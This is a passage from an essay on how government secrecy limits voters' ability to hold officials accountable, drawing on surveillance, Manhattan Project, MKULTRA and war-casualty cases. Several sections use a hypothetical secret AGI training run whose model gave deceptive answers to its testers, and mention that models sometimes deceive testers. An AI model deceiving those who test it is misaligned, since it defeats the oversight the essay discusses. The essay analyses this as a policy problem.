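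In January 2014, after half a year of leaks and debate, President Obama proposed changes to the programs. Half of Americans heard nothing about his proposals and another 41 percent heard just a little, according to Nextgov (2014). Many more Americans knew about the surveillance itself. FCW's *When Americans approve of government surveillance* (2015) reported that 87 percent had heard at least a little about it, based on a Pew survey released nearly two years after the first disclosures. But only 31 percent had heard a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views on Government Surveillance Programs*.

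Of those who had heard a lot about the surveillance, 34 percent were very concerned about it, compared with 17 percent of all adults. The details may have alarmed people, or people who were already worried may have read more about it.

All of these figures were collected after one of the most heavily reported leaks in American history. When voters re-elected Obama seven months before the leak, they had only scattered press reports to go on. Public awareness of a program that nobody leaks must be close to zero.

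AI is far more familiar to the public than surveillance was. In February 2026, 48 percent of adults had heard a lot about AI and another 48 percent had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). In 2022, only 26 percent had heard a lot. Poll results are mixed on whether people feel they understand it better. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 percent of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier. But Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45 percent felt they knew a great deal or a good amount, slightly fewer than in 2025.

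Questions that test knowledge give lower figures. In April 2026, only 34 percent of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", the technology behind chatbots (YouGov (2026)). People can judge AI policy without knowing the abbreviation, but other mistakes are more serious. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra (2026)) reanalyzed a Searchlight Institute survey of 2,301 adults from August 2025. Asked what ChatGPT does with a question, 45 percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. A voter who thinks of AI as a database will find it hard to see how a model could deceive its testers.

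Even so, Americans have firm opinions about what the government should do, though many don't know what the results would be. In the summer of 2026, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 1 percent were unsure, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the center's survey that spring, 30 percent were unsure how AI would affect American competition with China.

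### How voters with little knowledge can choose well

A general sense of the direction of security policy may be enough to influence a presidential election. Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida (1989) argued in *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* that voters had opinions on foreign and defense policy, could readily recall them, and saw clear differences between the candidates. The prevailing view among scholars in the 1980s was that Americans knew little and had weak opinions about foreign affairs, so the subject hardly affected their votes.

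Baker (2000) describes surveys from around the 1980 and 1984 elections that asked people to place themselves on seven-point scales. For a substantial part of the electorate, opinions on foreign policy came to mind as easily as opinions on domestic policy, and those foreign policy opinions affected votes in both elections.

Ronald Reagan ran in both elections and promised a large military buildup, so the candidates were unusually easy to tell apart. Voters could want more or less defense spending without being able to name any missile. This is good evidence that elections can steer the overall size and direction of security policy, at least when candidates disagree openly, but much weaker evidence about particular programs, which the scales didn't cover.

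Voters also know more about individual decisions than the quiz scores suggest. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki asked people how their representative had voted on major bills. On the average bill, 43 percent were right and 19 percent wrong, and most of the rest were unsure. If the wrong answers were blind guesses, about as many of the right answers were too, so perhaps a quarter of constituents knew how their representative had voted. The representative's actual vote affected people's beliefs about three times as strongly as the representative's party did, so people were not just inferring the vote from party.

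In a 2009 experiment, Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki told some constituents how their representative had voted on two bills. Learning of a vote they agreed with raised approval by about 10 percentage points, but people who already knew about the votes hardly changed their ratings. Issues mattered about as much to people with little interest in politics as to those with a lot.

These results are strong evidence against the complaint that voters are too ignorant to hold elected officials to account. However, all the votes were public, and the researchers chose them from lists of the most important votes in Congress. A constituent who was unsure could have looked up the answer in a minute.

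In *The Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1992) studied decades of American polls and found that opinion as a whole was fairly stable and usually changed sensibly in response to events, even though individuals often gave shaky answers. They explained this partly by arguing that individual errors point in different directions and largely cancel out.

In a hypothetical election, a million voters choose between two policies, one better than the other. The 100,000 who understand the question all pick the better policy. The other 900,000 guess and split almost evenly, usually within a thousand votes of 450,000 each. The better policy wins by about 550,000 votes to 450,000, even though nine in ten voters guessed.

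Voters can do better than guess by using cues, which are simple signals such as the position of a party or a trusted group. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, studied Californians who had voted on five complicated ballot measures about car insurance. Those who knew few details but knew which measure the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters.

Parties can also give voters cues once they take different positions. Delli Carpini points out that in 1956 and 1960, when the two parties had similar records on civil rights, about a fifth of Americans saw the Democrats as the more liberal party on federal aid to minorities, and about a fifth saw the Republicans that way. In 1964 and 1968, after the parties had moved apart, between 50 and 60 percent named the Democrats.

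Following a party is a risky way to judge a security program, though, because knowing which party runs it gives voters very little information about whether it is run well. In 2006, under a Republican president, 59 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans thought the media should report the government's secret methods of fighting terrorism. By July 2013, under a Democratic president, the figures were 45 and 43 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013). The most likely explanation is that many people trusted secrecy more when their own party was in charge of it.

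### When everyone gets the same account

Voters' errors cancel out only if they are independent. When a program is classified, nearly everyone relies on the same few official statements, so voters tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose the government describes a risky program as safe, and as a result 56 percent of the 900,000 uninformed voters choose the worse policy. That policy gets 504,000 votes. The better policy gets 396,000 votes from uninformed voters and 100,000 from informed voters, so it loses by 8,000. A larger electorate would not help, because adding voters averages out random errors but does not reduce an error that voters share.

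Classification also leaves few voters informed. If only a dozen people know the facts, almost any lean toward one side among the rest decides the result. Page and Shapiro recognized that a government could mislead the public in this way, and thought the danger was greatest in foreign affairs, where officials control much of the information.

The public does not always believe the official account. In July 2013, Obama and other senior officials insisted that the NSA was collecting only "metadata", such as phone numbers and email addresses. Pew found that 63 percent of Americans thought the government was also collecting the content of calls and emails. They were partly right, because although the bulk phone program did not record conversations, a separate program collected the content of some internet communications.

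Suspicion like this can keep an official statement from misleading everyone, but it doesn't help voters decide which programs to vote against, because someone who distrusts every secret program distrusts the careful and careless ones equally.

### An open vote on a fighter and a program known to eight legislators

In July 2009 the US Senate voted on whether to spend $1.75 billion on seven more F-22 fighter aircraft. Hardly any voters could have judged how many stealth fighters the air force needed, but they could see who was on each side. President Obama opposed the purchase, as did his defense secretary, Robert Gates, whom a Republican president had first appointed. The Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, led the effort to stop it. Supporters of the purchase included a Republican from Georgia, where workers assembled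 the plane, and a Democrat from Connecticut, where workers built its engines.

McCain's position was especially informative because he had just run for president against Obama and usually favored a strong military. Suppose a voter initially thinks the extra planes are equally likely to be wasteful or necessary. If a senator like McCain would oppose a wasteful purchase 60 percent of the time and a necessary one 10 percent of the time, his opposition should raise the voter's estimate of the probability that the planes are wasteful from 50 to 86 percent. Support from a senator whose state builds the plane should barely change that estimate, since that senator would probably support the purchase either way.

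The Senate voted 58 to 40 to drop the seven planes. A voter could form a reasonable view of that decision in ten minutes and check how both home-state senators had voted, although experts could still disagree about whether it was wise. The cues worked because people who knew the subject were free to disagree in public, and voters knew enough about those people's interests to decide whom to trust.

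Suppose the AGI training run from the opening example is part of a compartmented program, which even people with high security clearances cannot learn about without specific permission. The president tells only eight members of Congress about the alarming tests: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each of the two intelligence committees. Three of them think the run should stop, and five would let it continue.

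None of the eight members can say so publicly, so voters hear nothing from the three objectors, the five supporters, or the other 527 members of Congress, who know nothing about the run. If the eight would keep quiet whether the run was safe or dangerous, their silence should not change a voter's estimate of its safety. A voter who thought there was a 50 percent chance that it was safe should still think so. A public assurance from the White House that the project is safe adds little, because the White House would probably give it either way.

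Voters also get little help from the other usual sources of cues. The parties have no public positions on the run, and the scientists and retired generals who argue about fighter planes on television have not heard of it. One of the objectors might hint that something is wrong, or a researcher might resign without giving a reason. Either would be only a weak cue, since voters could not tell what the objection was about, and a colleague with the same clearance could contradict it without showing any evidence.

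Outside experts can still help voters judge the project as a whole. An AI researcher with no clearance can explain in public why models sometimes deceive their testers, and argue that any government project should have a rule for stopping a run. Voters already seem receptive to such arguments. In September 2026, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the researcher cannot tell voters whether the project's model is deceptive, or whether the people in charge are following the rule.

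Cues can return quickly once a secret is out. On July 24, 2013, seven weeks after the first Snowden story, the House of Representatives narrowly rejected an amendment to scale back the NSA's collection of phone records. Party was a poor guide to the issue, since 36 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans disapproved of the data collection. But constituents could now look up how their representative had voted on a program most of them had not known about in May. If somebody leaked the test results on the first day and Congress moved just as fast, the House would still not vote until five weeks after the decision about the training run.

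## What secrecy keeps from voters and from their representatives

In the 2012 election, few Americans could have asked a candidate about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, because few knew it existed. The size of the NSA's budget was also secret, but voters knew the agency had a budget, so they could have asked about it. Voters who dislike a secret they know about can at least support candidates who promise to reveal it.

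### Known secrets and unsuspected ones

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly estimate what. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and other officials, so nobody outside the group can check or influence what they do. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, such as the two sides of a contract. Pozen adapted it to governments, where a few people may know everything about a secret, others only that it exists, and everyone else nothing.

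Secrets vary in depth, depending on how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would add few people, but it would make the secret much shallower, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law and they would probably object. Timing matters just as much. If the public learned of the plot immediately after the killing, Pozen would still count it as a deep secret, because nobody outside the group could have influenced the decision.

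A secret also seems deeper the more specifically one describes it. Americans in 1943 assumed that their government was developing new weapons, so a secret weapons program would not have surprised them, but hardly anyone expected an atomic bomb.

The NSA's secret benchmark for AI models is a shallow secret, since the executive order of June 2026 made its existence public. A candidate could promise to publish the benchmark or let outside experts inspect it. The alarming test results in the AGI example are a deep secret, known to a dozen people on the same project with the same clearances. Voters might guess that such tests sometimes go badly, but would have no reason to ask about this one.

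Pozen expects deep secrets mostly in the executive branch. Congress has members from rival parties, and each party gains from exposing the other's misconduct. The executive branch lacks that built-in rivalry, and it also produces secrets on an enormous scale. Its agencies reported 23.4 million classification actions in fiscal year 2008.

### Policies that fail if the public can judge them

Some secrets serve a purpose that most voters would support. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, described the dilemma this creates. Citizens of a democracy should be able to judge what their government does and hold officials to account for it, but some policies work only if citizens do not know about them. For example, the police cannot infiltrate a gang if they announce which officers they will send.

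The dilemma is sharpest when revealing a secret would cut off a source of information. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, gives the example of the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Publishing the decoded messages would have helped the public assess the danger of war, but Japan would have changed its codes and the Americans would have lost access to its messages. But Chinen thinks officials often overstate this argument. Rivals already know about many intelligence methods, and a source deserves protection only to the extent that its information is good and policymakers use it.

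Thompson's solution, which he developed with Amy Gutmann and calls second-order publicity, is to let the public debate the rules of secrecy without seeing the secrets. Voters could decide, for example, that a government AGI laboratory may hide how its models work but must announce within a week that it has halted a run for safety reasons. Elections can then influence the rules, because candidates can disagree about them openly.

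In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) argues that no rule can cover every emergency. If an unforeseen threat appears, officials can argue that it is grave enough to override the rule, and anyone who has already accepted secrecy in emergencies will struggle to refuse. She concludes that necessity never gives officials democratic authority to keep a secret. At most, citizens may later be glad that officials acted as they did, which she calls vindication. She criticizes Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project because he considers self-preservation the most basic task of a democracy.

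Mokrosinska's objection is strong against a rule that allows secrecy "when national security requires it", because officials decide when that condition is met. A rule that sets a deadline and names the person who must report gives officials less discretion. They can still break it, but it is harder for them to claim that they are following it.

### Letting the public judge later

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar doubts that a legal right to information would give voters the facts they need before an election. Elections check a president only if voters know what the president has done, and the president largely controls what they know about secret programs. Freedom-of-information laws exempt properly classified documents. Judges can review the classification, but they usually have to rely on officials to estimate the harm a release would cause. The CIA's *Secrets and Leaks*, a review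 of the book, likewise treats the executive's control over information as the main difficulty for judges, legislators and journalists. The remaining source is officials who leak, but nobody elected them and they may have motives of their own.

Colaresi (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Secrecy Dilemma* that a democracy can have both secrecy and accountability if it has them at different times. Leaders keep a program secret while secrecy is useful, and oversight institutions later give the public enough information to punish those who proved incompetent or corrupt. Leaders also benefit, because people have more reason to support secret programs if they expect to eventually learn what the programs did.

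Colaresi's answer works well for a program that voters can still change. Suppose a secret satellite program costs $1 billion a year for ten years and is a waste of money. If the public learns of it after five years and elects a government that cancels it, voters save $5 billion and can punish the party that spent the first $5 billion. Disclosure after ten years saves no money, though voters can still punish someone and the next program may be better.

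Colaresi's answer is weaker for a decision that nobody can undo, because only officials' fear of later disclosure can protect people from it. The longer the delay, the less officials have to fear. Suppose an official has a 15 percent chance each year of leaving public life for good. The chance that the official is still there to take the blame is 44 percent after five years and 2 percent after 25, when most old American secrets come up for automatic declassification.

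Governments can also lengthen the delay. Mokrosinska describes how British ministers used a veto meant for exceptional cases to block the release of cabinet minutes from March 2003 about military action in Iraq. The information commissioner warned that if ministers kept using the veto this way, the public would not see the most important cabinet discussions for 30 years. Britain would hold about six general elections in that time, even at the slowest pace its law allows.

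### Five secrets and the elections they affected

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Congress paid for it through items in the Army's budget that did not reveal their purpose. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and in June he told four senators. Almost all of the other 524 members of Congress kept voting for the money without knowing what it was for.

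One of them was Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In June 1943 Stimson asked him to stop inquiring into a huge plant in Washington State, and Truman agreed. He had heard a rumor that the plant was for a secret explosive weapon, and mentioned it in a letter the next month. But nobody briefed him on the project when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson first told him about it on the evening of April 12, a few hours after President Roosevelt's death, and gave him a full account on April 25, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

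When Americans voted in November 1944, they did not know that the next president would probably have to decide whether to use an atomic bomb. Many could see that Roosevelt was unwell, but they could not consider whether Truman was the right person to make that decision. Truman himself did not know that he might have to make it.

Roosevelt's opponent in that election, Governor Thomas Dewey of New York, had heard a different secret, that the United States had been reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages before Pearl Harbor. He was considering accusing Roosevelt of ignoring the warnings. In September 1944 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote to ask him not to mention the codes. The opening paragraphs asked Dewey to read on only if he would keep the contents secret, so he stopped there. Marshall then sent a second version on easier terms. He explained that Japan was still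 using some of the same codes and that the Allies learned much about Hitler's plans from messages sent by the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. He also wrote that Roosevelt did not know about the letter.

Dewey kept silent and lost by more than seven percentage points. Voters did not know that their government had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages in 1941, so they could not ask why the attack on Pearl Harbor had still surprised it. The answer might have satisfied them, since Marshall told Dewey that the messages available before the attack had not mentioned Hawaii. This was a severe case of Thompson's dilemma, because a public debate could have led to many Allied deaths. The letters came out during a congressional inquiry in late 1945, which was early for state secrets but months after Roosevelt had died.

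Officials who keep a secret can also choose when to reveal it. In 1977 President Carter canceled the B-1 bomber, and Republicans accused him of weakening the country's defenses. The Pentagon was already working in secret on stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. On August 22, 1980, about ten weeks before the presidential election, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the technology existed. He said press leaks had left little point in denying it. Ronald Reagan, the Republican candidate, accused the administration of revealing it to win votes.

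On election day in 1980, voters knew that stealth technology existed, but not how well it worked, how much it cost, or whether it justified canceling the B-1. The administration had disclosed only what helped its case. Carter still lost by almost ten points. The F-117 stealth fighter entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 10, 1988, two days after a presidential election.

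Voters in the 2004 presidential election did not know that President Bush had let the NSA monitor some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. Reporters at *The New York Times* had learned of the program before the election. Officials told the editors that publishing the story would help terrorists, and the paper held it until December 16, 2005, more than 13 months after Bush won a second term. The executive editor, Bill Keller, later acknowledged that a draft had existed before the election.

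Voters in 2004 did not know about the program, and those who believed the president were misinformed about it. In April of that year, Bush told an audience in Buffalo that wiretaps required a court order and that nothing had changed. It is hard to say whether the truth would have changed the election result. Bush won Ohio, the decisive state, by only about 119,000 votes, but when Americans learned of the program, they were fairly evenly divided over it in polls.

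Chevaline, a British program, lasted through three general elections. It was meant to help the warheads of Britain's submarine-launched Polaris missiles get past the defenses around Moscow. A Conservative government started it in the early 1970s, and the Labour governments that followed continued it in secret. The public learned of it in January 1980, when the Conservative defense secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that it would cost about £1 billion. The 1972 estimate was £175 million, although inflation accounts for a good part of the increase.

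In both 1974 elections and the 1979 election, voters did not know that the program existed or that its cost was rising fast. Labour's October 1974 manifesto renounced any move toward a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could argue that an improved warhead was not a new generation, but voters could not judge an argument they never heard. Voting the government out would not have worked either, because both main parties had run the program and a vote to punish one would have helped the other.

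### Why a manager may prefer not to know

Secrecy also keeps information from the people in charge of a program, who may prefer not to have it. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky 2024) presents a mathematical model of internal secrecy, meaning secrecy between colleagues or between staff and their superiors.

In the model, a researcher has an idea that might prove very useful or very harmful, and a pilot study would give a good indication of which. The pilot has a political cost, because it may waste money or hurt someone, and deploying the finished product has a separate one. Whoever authorizes a step, the researcher or her manager, bears its full cost, and the other bears a fraction of it for working at the same agency. The researcher needs the manager's approval to begin in an open agency, but in a secret one she can start without telling him.

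Suppose authorizing the pilot costs 10, authorizing deployment costs 20, and the other person bears a fifth of each. The pilot has a 20 percent chance of going well enough for the manager to deploy the product, which would then be worth 60 to each of them. In this invented example, the two people have exactly the same aims and costs.

If the researcher asks for permission, the manager refuses, because approving the pilot would cost him 10 for a 20 percent chance of gaining 40 (the 60 minus the cost of deployment), which is worth only 8. But the researcher would bear only 4 of the deployment cost, so success is worth 56 to her and a 20 percent chance of it is worth 11.2. She is willing to pay 10 for the pilot, so she runs it in secret. The manager then bears only 2 of the pilot's cost and has the same chance of success, worth 8 to him, so on average he gains 6 from a study he would have forbidden.

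Now suppose he could find out what she is doing without effort or expense. If he found the pilot and let it continue, he would be responsible for it and would lose 2 on average. If he stopped it, he would get nothing. Since ignorance is worth 6 to him, he does not look, even if he suspects that she is hiding something controversial. But standard theories of delegation predict that a manager who can monitor staff perfectly, without effort or expense, will always do so.

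Congress could change this by holding managers responsible for steps they did not know about. If the person who did not authorize a step bore nine-tenths of its cost instead of a fifth, the secret pilot would be worth only 8.4 to the researcher, and she would not start it. The manager would also be worse off remaining ignorant. Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Congress may not do this because it wants the inventions that secret research sometimes produces, and because sharing more details inside the government makes it easier for foreign spies to learn them.

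Voters affect these incentives too. They expect the head of an ordinary department to know what the staff are doing, but they more readily excuse ignorance in a secret agency. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. Joseph and Poznansky note that Reagan avoided some of the blame by saying that subordinates had acted without his knowledge. If voters punish only leaders who knew what was happening, leaders have a reason to avoid finding out. A president who would take the blame for continuing a dangerous AGI training run may prefer not to hear about alarming test results. A rule that only the secretary can restart a halted run would make it much harder for the secretary to plead ignorance, and harder for the president to blame a technician.

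The CIA's MKULTRA program, a search for methods of mind control, fits the model closely. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, set aside $300,000 for it without the usual financial controls and gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb wide freedom to experiment. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including men whom sex workers had lured to a safe house in San Francisco. An Army employee, Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window after the team secretly drugged him. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticizing his judgment, but investigators did not examine the whole program, and the experiments continued.

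The public learned of MKULTRA in the 1970s, five presidential elections after it began under Eisenhower. By then, Eisenhower and Dulles were dead. Gottlieb had to testify before the Senate and later faced lawsuits.

The evidence about motives is less complete. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his superiors. He destroyed the program's files on the orders of Richard Helms, a later director who had known more about MKULTRA than Dulles did. Joseph and Poznansky infer Gottlieb's reasons mainly from how controversial the experiments were and from officials' later statements that they would have stopped the experiments.

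Their other case, the CORONA project, produced something valuable, the first American spy satellite. The Air Force began the work fairly openly and reported its details to Congress. Donald Quarles, the Air Force's civilian head, forbade the team to build even a test model without his approval and refused to start serious development, partly because the technology was unproven and the administration wanted to cut spending. The team then planned to cancel the project publicly and restart it in secret at the CIA, whose director could spend money without explaining what it was for.

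CORONA is weaker evidence for the model than MKULTRA. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, before the new arrangement was in place, and the launch changed officials' minds about whether satellites were worth the money. President Eisenhower also knew about CORONA and approved it himself, reportedly in a note on the back of an envelope. Secrecy kept the details from Congress and the voters, but not from the president.

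### Whether voters mind secrecy

Leaders have less reason to avoid secrecy if voters forgive it. In opinion polls, Americans seem to dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, they preferred open military action to covert action. But they may oppose covert action because they expect it to fail or involve brutal methods, not because they object to secrecy.

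To separate these reasons, *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) used three survey experiments from November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about invented foreign crises, such as a rebellion against a brutal dictator, in which the US government decided to help the rebels. Some versions said the government had informed the public, and others said it had kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 to 7. They were then told, at random, that the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the government's actions again.

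In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by 0.6 points before people knew the result, but by only about 0.16 points afterward. Success raised approval by 1.2 points. People rated secret successes about 4.2 on average and open failures about 3.2.

Participants minded secrecy more when it had no purpose. In another experiment, some read that military experts thought secrecy would not affect the outcome, but the government had kept the operation secret anyway. This lowered approval by 0.9 points at first and by 0.55 once people knew the result. Even then, the operation's success affected approval more than twice as much as secrecy did. Myrick found no evidence that people objected more strongly to secrecy when the operation involved troops, or when most of the public opposed it.

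The first experiment gives a rough idea of a leader's incentives. If secrecy lowers approval by 0.16 points and success raises it by 1.2, a leader gains approval by keeping an operation secret whenever secrecy increases the chance of success by more than about 13 percentage points. This assumes that the public always finds out. If the public often doesn't, secrecy is even more attractive.

Real voters might be harsher than the participants, because an opposition party would attack the government for hiding the operation, and nobody did so in the experiments. But the participants always learned whether the operation had worked, and real voters often don't, because a government that controls the information can announce its successes and keep its failures classified.

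### A program that its own staff cannot fully explain

Secrecy hid the atomic bomb from the public, but the physicists who built it understood how it worked. Six days after Hiroshima, the government published a technical history of the project, and outside scientists could follow much of the work. Opening an AI project's files might reveal far less, because its developers may not fully understand how their system works.

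The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that national security AI is opaque in two ways. Classification hides the program from outsiders, and the AI's workings are hard to understand even for people with full access. In the AGI example, the dozen specialists know that the model gave deceptive answers, but they may not know why, or whether it would do so again outside the tests. Voters would face the same uncertainty even if they could read every document.

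In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) considers this combination a serious obstacle to oversight and praises Deeks for showing how it works in practice. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data that contractors used to train a system. Legislators may not learn that an intelligence report relied on AI, or why an automated weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not want to know, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. According to Deeks, only the executive branch has so far set substantive rules for its own use of AI in national security.

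Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI, ban it from nuclear command and control, and require reports to Congress like those for covert operations. She also wants agencies to explain publicly why and how they intend to use AI. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that agencies will volunteer much, and points out that general explanations can easily turn into boilerplate. For example, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what is appropriate.

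Patel is more confident that Congress could force agencies to release information. Congress has already required them to consider releasing important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Although officials have blacked out parts of many of these opinions, the public has learned from them how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. Patel suggests similarly declassifying parts of the government's inventories of high-impact national security AI or publishing summaries of them.

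Patel also asks what agencies would report. The rules for covert action were written for distinct events, such as an operation with a start date, but an AI system that helps battlefield commanders may run around the clock and influence thousands of decisions. A training run fits such rules more easily because people have to decide to start, halt or restart it. A law could require a report of each such decision, even if nobody yet understood why the model had behaved as it did.

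## Whether voters judge leaders by results

Voters who know nothing about how a security program works may still notice its results. Retrospective voting means voting on how things went under the people in power, not on their promises or the details of their policies. If voters do this well, secrecy is less of an obstacle to holding officials accountable than it seems, because officials could hide every decision and still lose office over the consequences.

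In *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), the political scientist V. O. Key argued that American voters largely judge leaders by results. Using polls from 1936 to 1960, he found that people who switched parties between presidential elections usually did so in the direction that fitted their opinion of the government's record. Morris Fiorina developed the idea in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). He pointed out that voters don't need to know what a government did about inflation or a foreign war, because they can see or feel how it turned out.

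Voting on results can work as sanction or as selection, and either way voters need to know only how things went, not why.

### War casualties

The clearest evidence from security policy concerns soldiers' deaths, because the Pentagon publishes each dead soldier's name and hometown. Karol and Miguel (2007), in *The Electoral Cost of War*, measured how much casualties in Iraq reduced George W. Bush's vote in the 2004 election. About 1,100 American troops and contractors had died there by then, and about 8,500 troops had been wounded. For each state and Washington, D.C., they compared the number of dead and wounded per 100,000 residents with the change in Bush's share of the vote since 2000.

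Each additional casualty per 100,000 residents was associated with a loss of about 0.6 percentage points in vote share. The average state had 3.4 casualties per 100,000, which implies a loss of about 2 points. Nationally, that is well over 200 votes for each person killed or wounded, more than a soldier's family and friends could account for. Much of the effect probably came from news coverage, since newspapers ran about 15 articles on the death of each soldier from their state.

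States with many casualties might have been turning against Bush for other reasons. To check this, Karol and Miguel looked at casualties after the election, which could not have influenced it, and found almost no link with the change in Bush's vote. The main result also held when they dropped any two states from the data.

However, a comparison between states can't measure the war's national effect. If the war led voters everywhere to rally behind Bush, he could have gained more votes nationally than he lost over local casualties. Karol and Miguel accept this possibility, but the national gain would have to be large. They also found that casualties lost him almost no votes in the South.

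Republicans suffered similar losses in the 2006 congressional elections. *Iraq casualties and the 2006 senate elections* (Kriner and Shen, 2007) found that Republican Senate candidates did worse, compared with 2000, in states and counties with more casualties. Republican senators seeking re-election in the hardest-hit states lost between two and four points, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Democrats won the Senate 51 to 49, taking Montana by less than one point and Virginia by less than half a point, so even a small effect could have decided control of the chamber. In House races, *The Iraq War, Partisanship, and Candidate Attributes* (Grose and Oppenheimer, 2007) found that the swing in Republican districts depended heavily on how many people from the district had died in Iraq.

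The evidence is mixed on whether voters care more about recent deaths. In *All Politics Are STILL Local* (UC Davis), Scott Gartner and Gary Segura found that senators lost votes in states with a disproportionate number of casualties in the weeks before the 2006 election. Karol and Miguel found that early deaths seemed to reduce Bush's vote in 2004 as much as late ones. If voters do forget quickly, a failure in a president's first year carries little electoral risk.

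Secret programs rarely produce results that voters can count. The CIA honors officers who died in service with stars carved into a wall at its headquarters, but some of their names remain secret. Hometown newspapers won't give extensive coverage to an officer whose death the government has not acknowledged.

### Terrorist attacks

A terrorist attack can make a failure by secret agencies visible to voters. On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, three days before a general election. Spaniards living abroad had already voted. In *Voting after the Bombings* (2011), José García Montalvo compared changes in their votes with changes among people in Spain, who voted after the attack. He estimated that the governing conservatives, who lost by about five points, would have won without the attack.

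Voters' reasons for punishing the government are less clear. The government had supported the Iraq War, which most Spaniards opposed. After the bombings it blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group, even as evidence mounted that Islamist militants had carried them out. Some voters may have been angrier about this claim than about the failure to prevent the bombings.

Berrebi and Klor's *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (2008) found, by contrast, that in Israel an attack in a town within three months of an election raised the right-wing parties' share of the vote there by 1.35 percentage points. This happened whether the left or the right was in power, so voters seem to have moved toward the parties they trusted to respond more firmly, rather than simply punishing the government. A right-wing government could therefore gain votes from an attack it had failed to prevent.

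### Why voters rarely reward prevention

Much security work is preventive. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward preventive work on natural disasters. They combined figures on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes for more than 3,000 counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. On average, it gained no votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood control.

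Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. The return would presumably fall if the government spent much more on preparedness, but it could fall a long way before the spending exceeded the damage it prevented.

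Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for voters' indifference. Relief often goes to individuals as payments, while flood defenses protect everyone in the area. Journalists cover dramatic rescues more than routine maintenance, and a project's benefits may appear only after the president who funded it has left office. Voters also can't see what would have happened without the project, so a family whose house stays dry may not know that a levee saved it.

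Even experts may be unable to tell whether prevention worked. In the late 1990s, American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion to keep computers from misreading the year 2000. Little went wrong on January 1, and many people concluded that the effort was a waste. Countries that had done much less also had few problems, so it is still hard to say how much of the spending was necessary.

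When disasters are rare, voters can learn very little from a good record. Suppose a careful government runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs a 2 percent risk. Over four years, the careful government will avoid a catastrophe 96 percent of the time and the careless one 92 percent. A voter who starts out thinking the government is equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it is careful from 50 to just 51 percent after four years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe should lower it to 34 percent, a much larger change, but voters get this information only after the harm has occurred.

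People may value prevention more than election results suggest. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Healy and Malhotra could still be right about votes, because people can approve of flood control without noticing who paid for it. A president could try to tell them, but officials who stop an attack through a classified program often can't claim credit because the details might reveal how they did it.

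### Punishing leaders for bad luck

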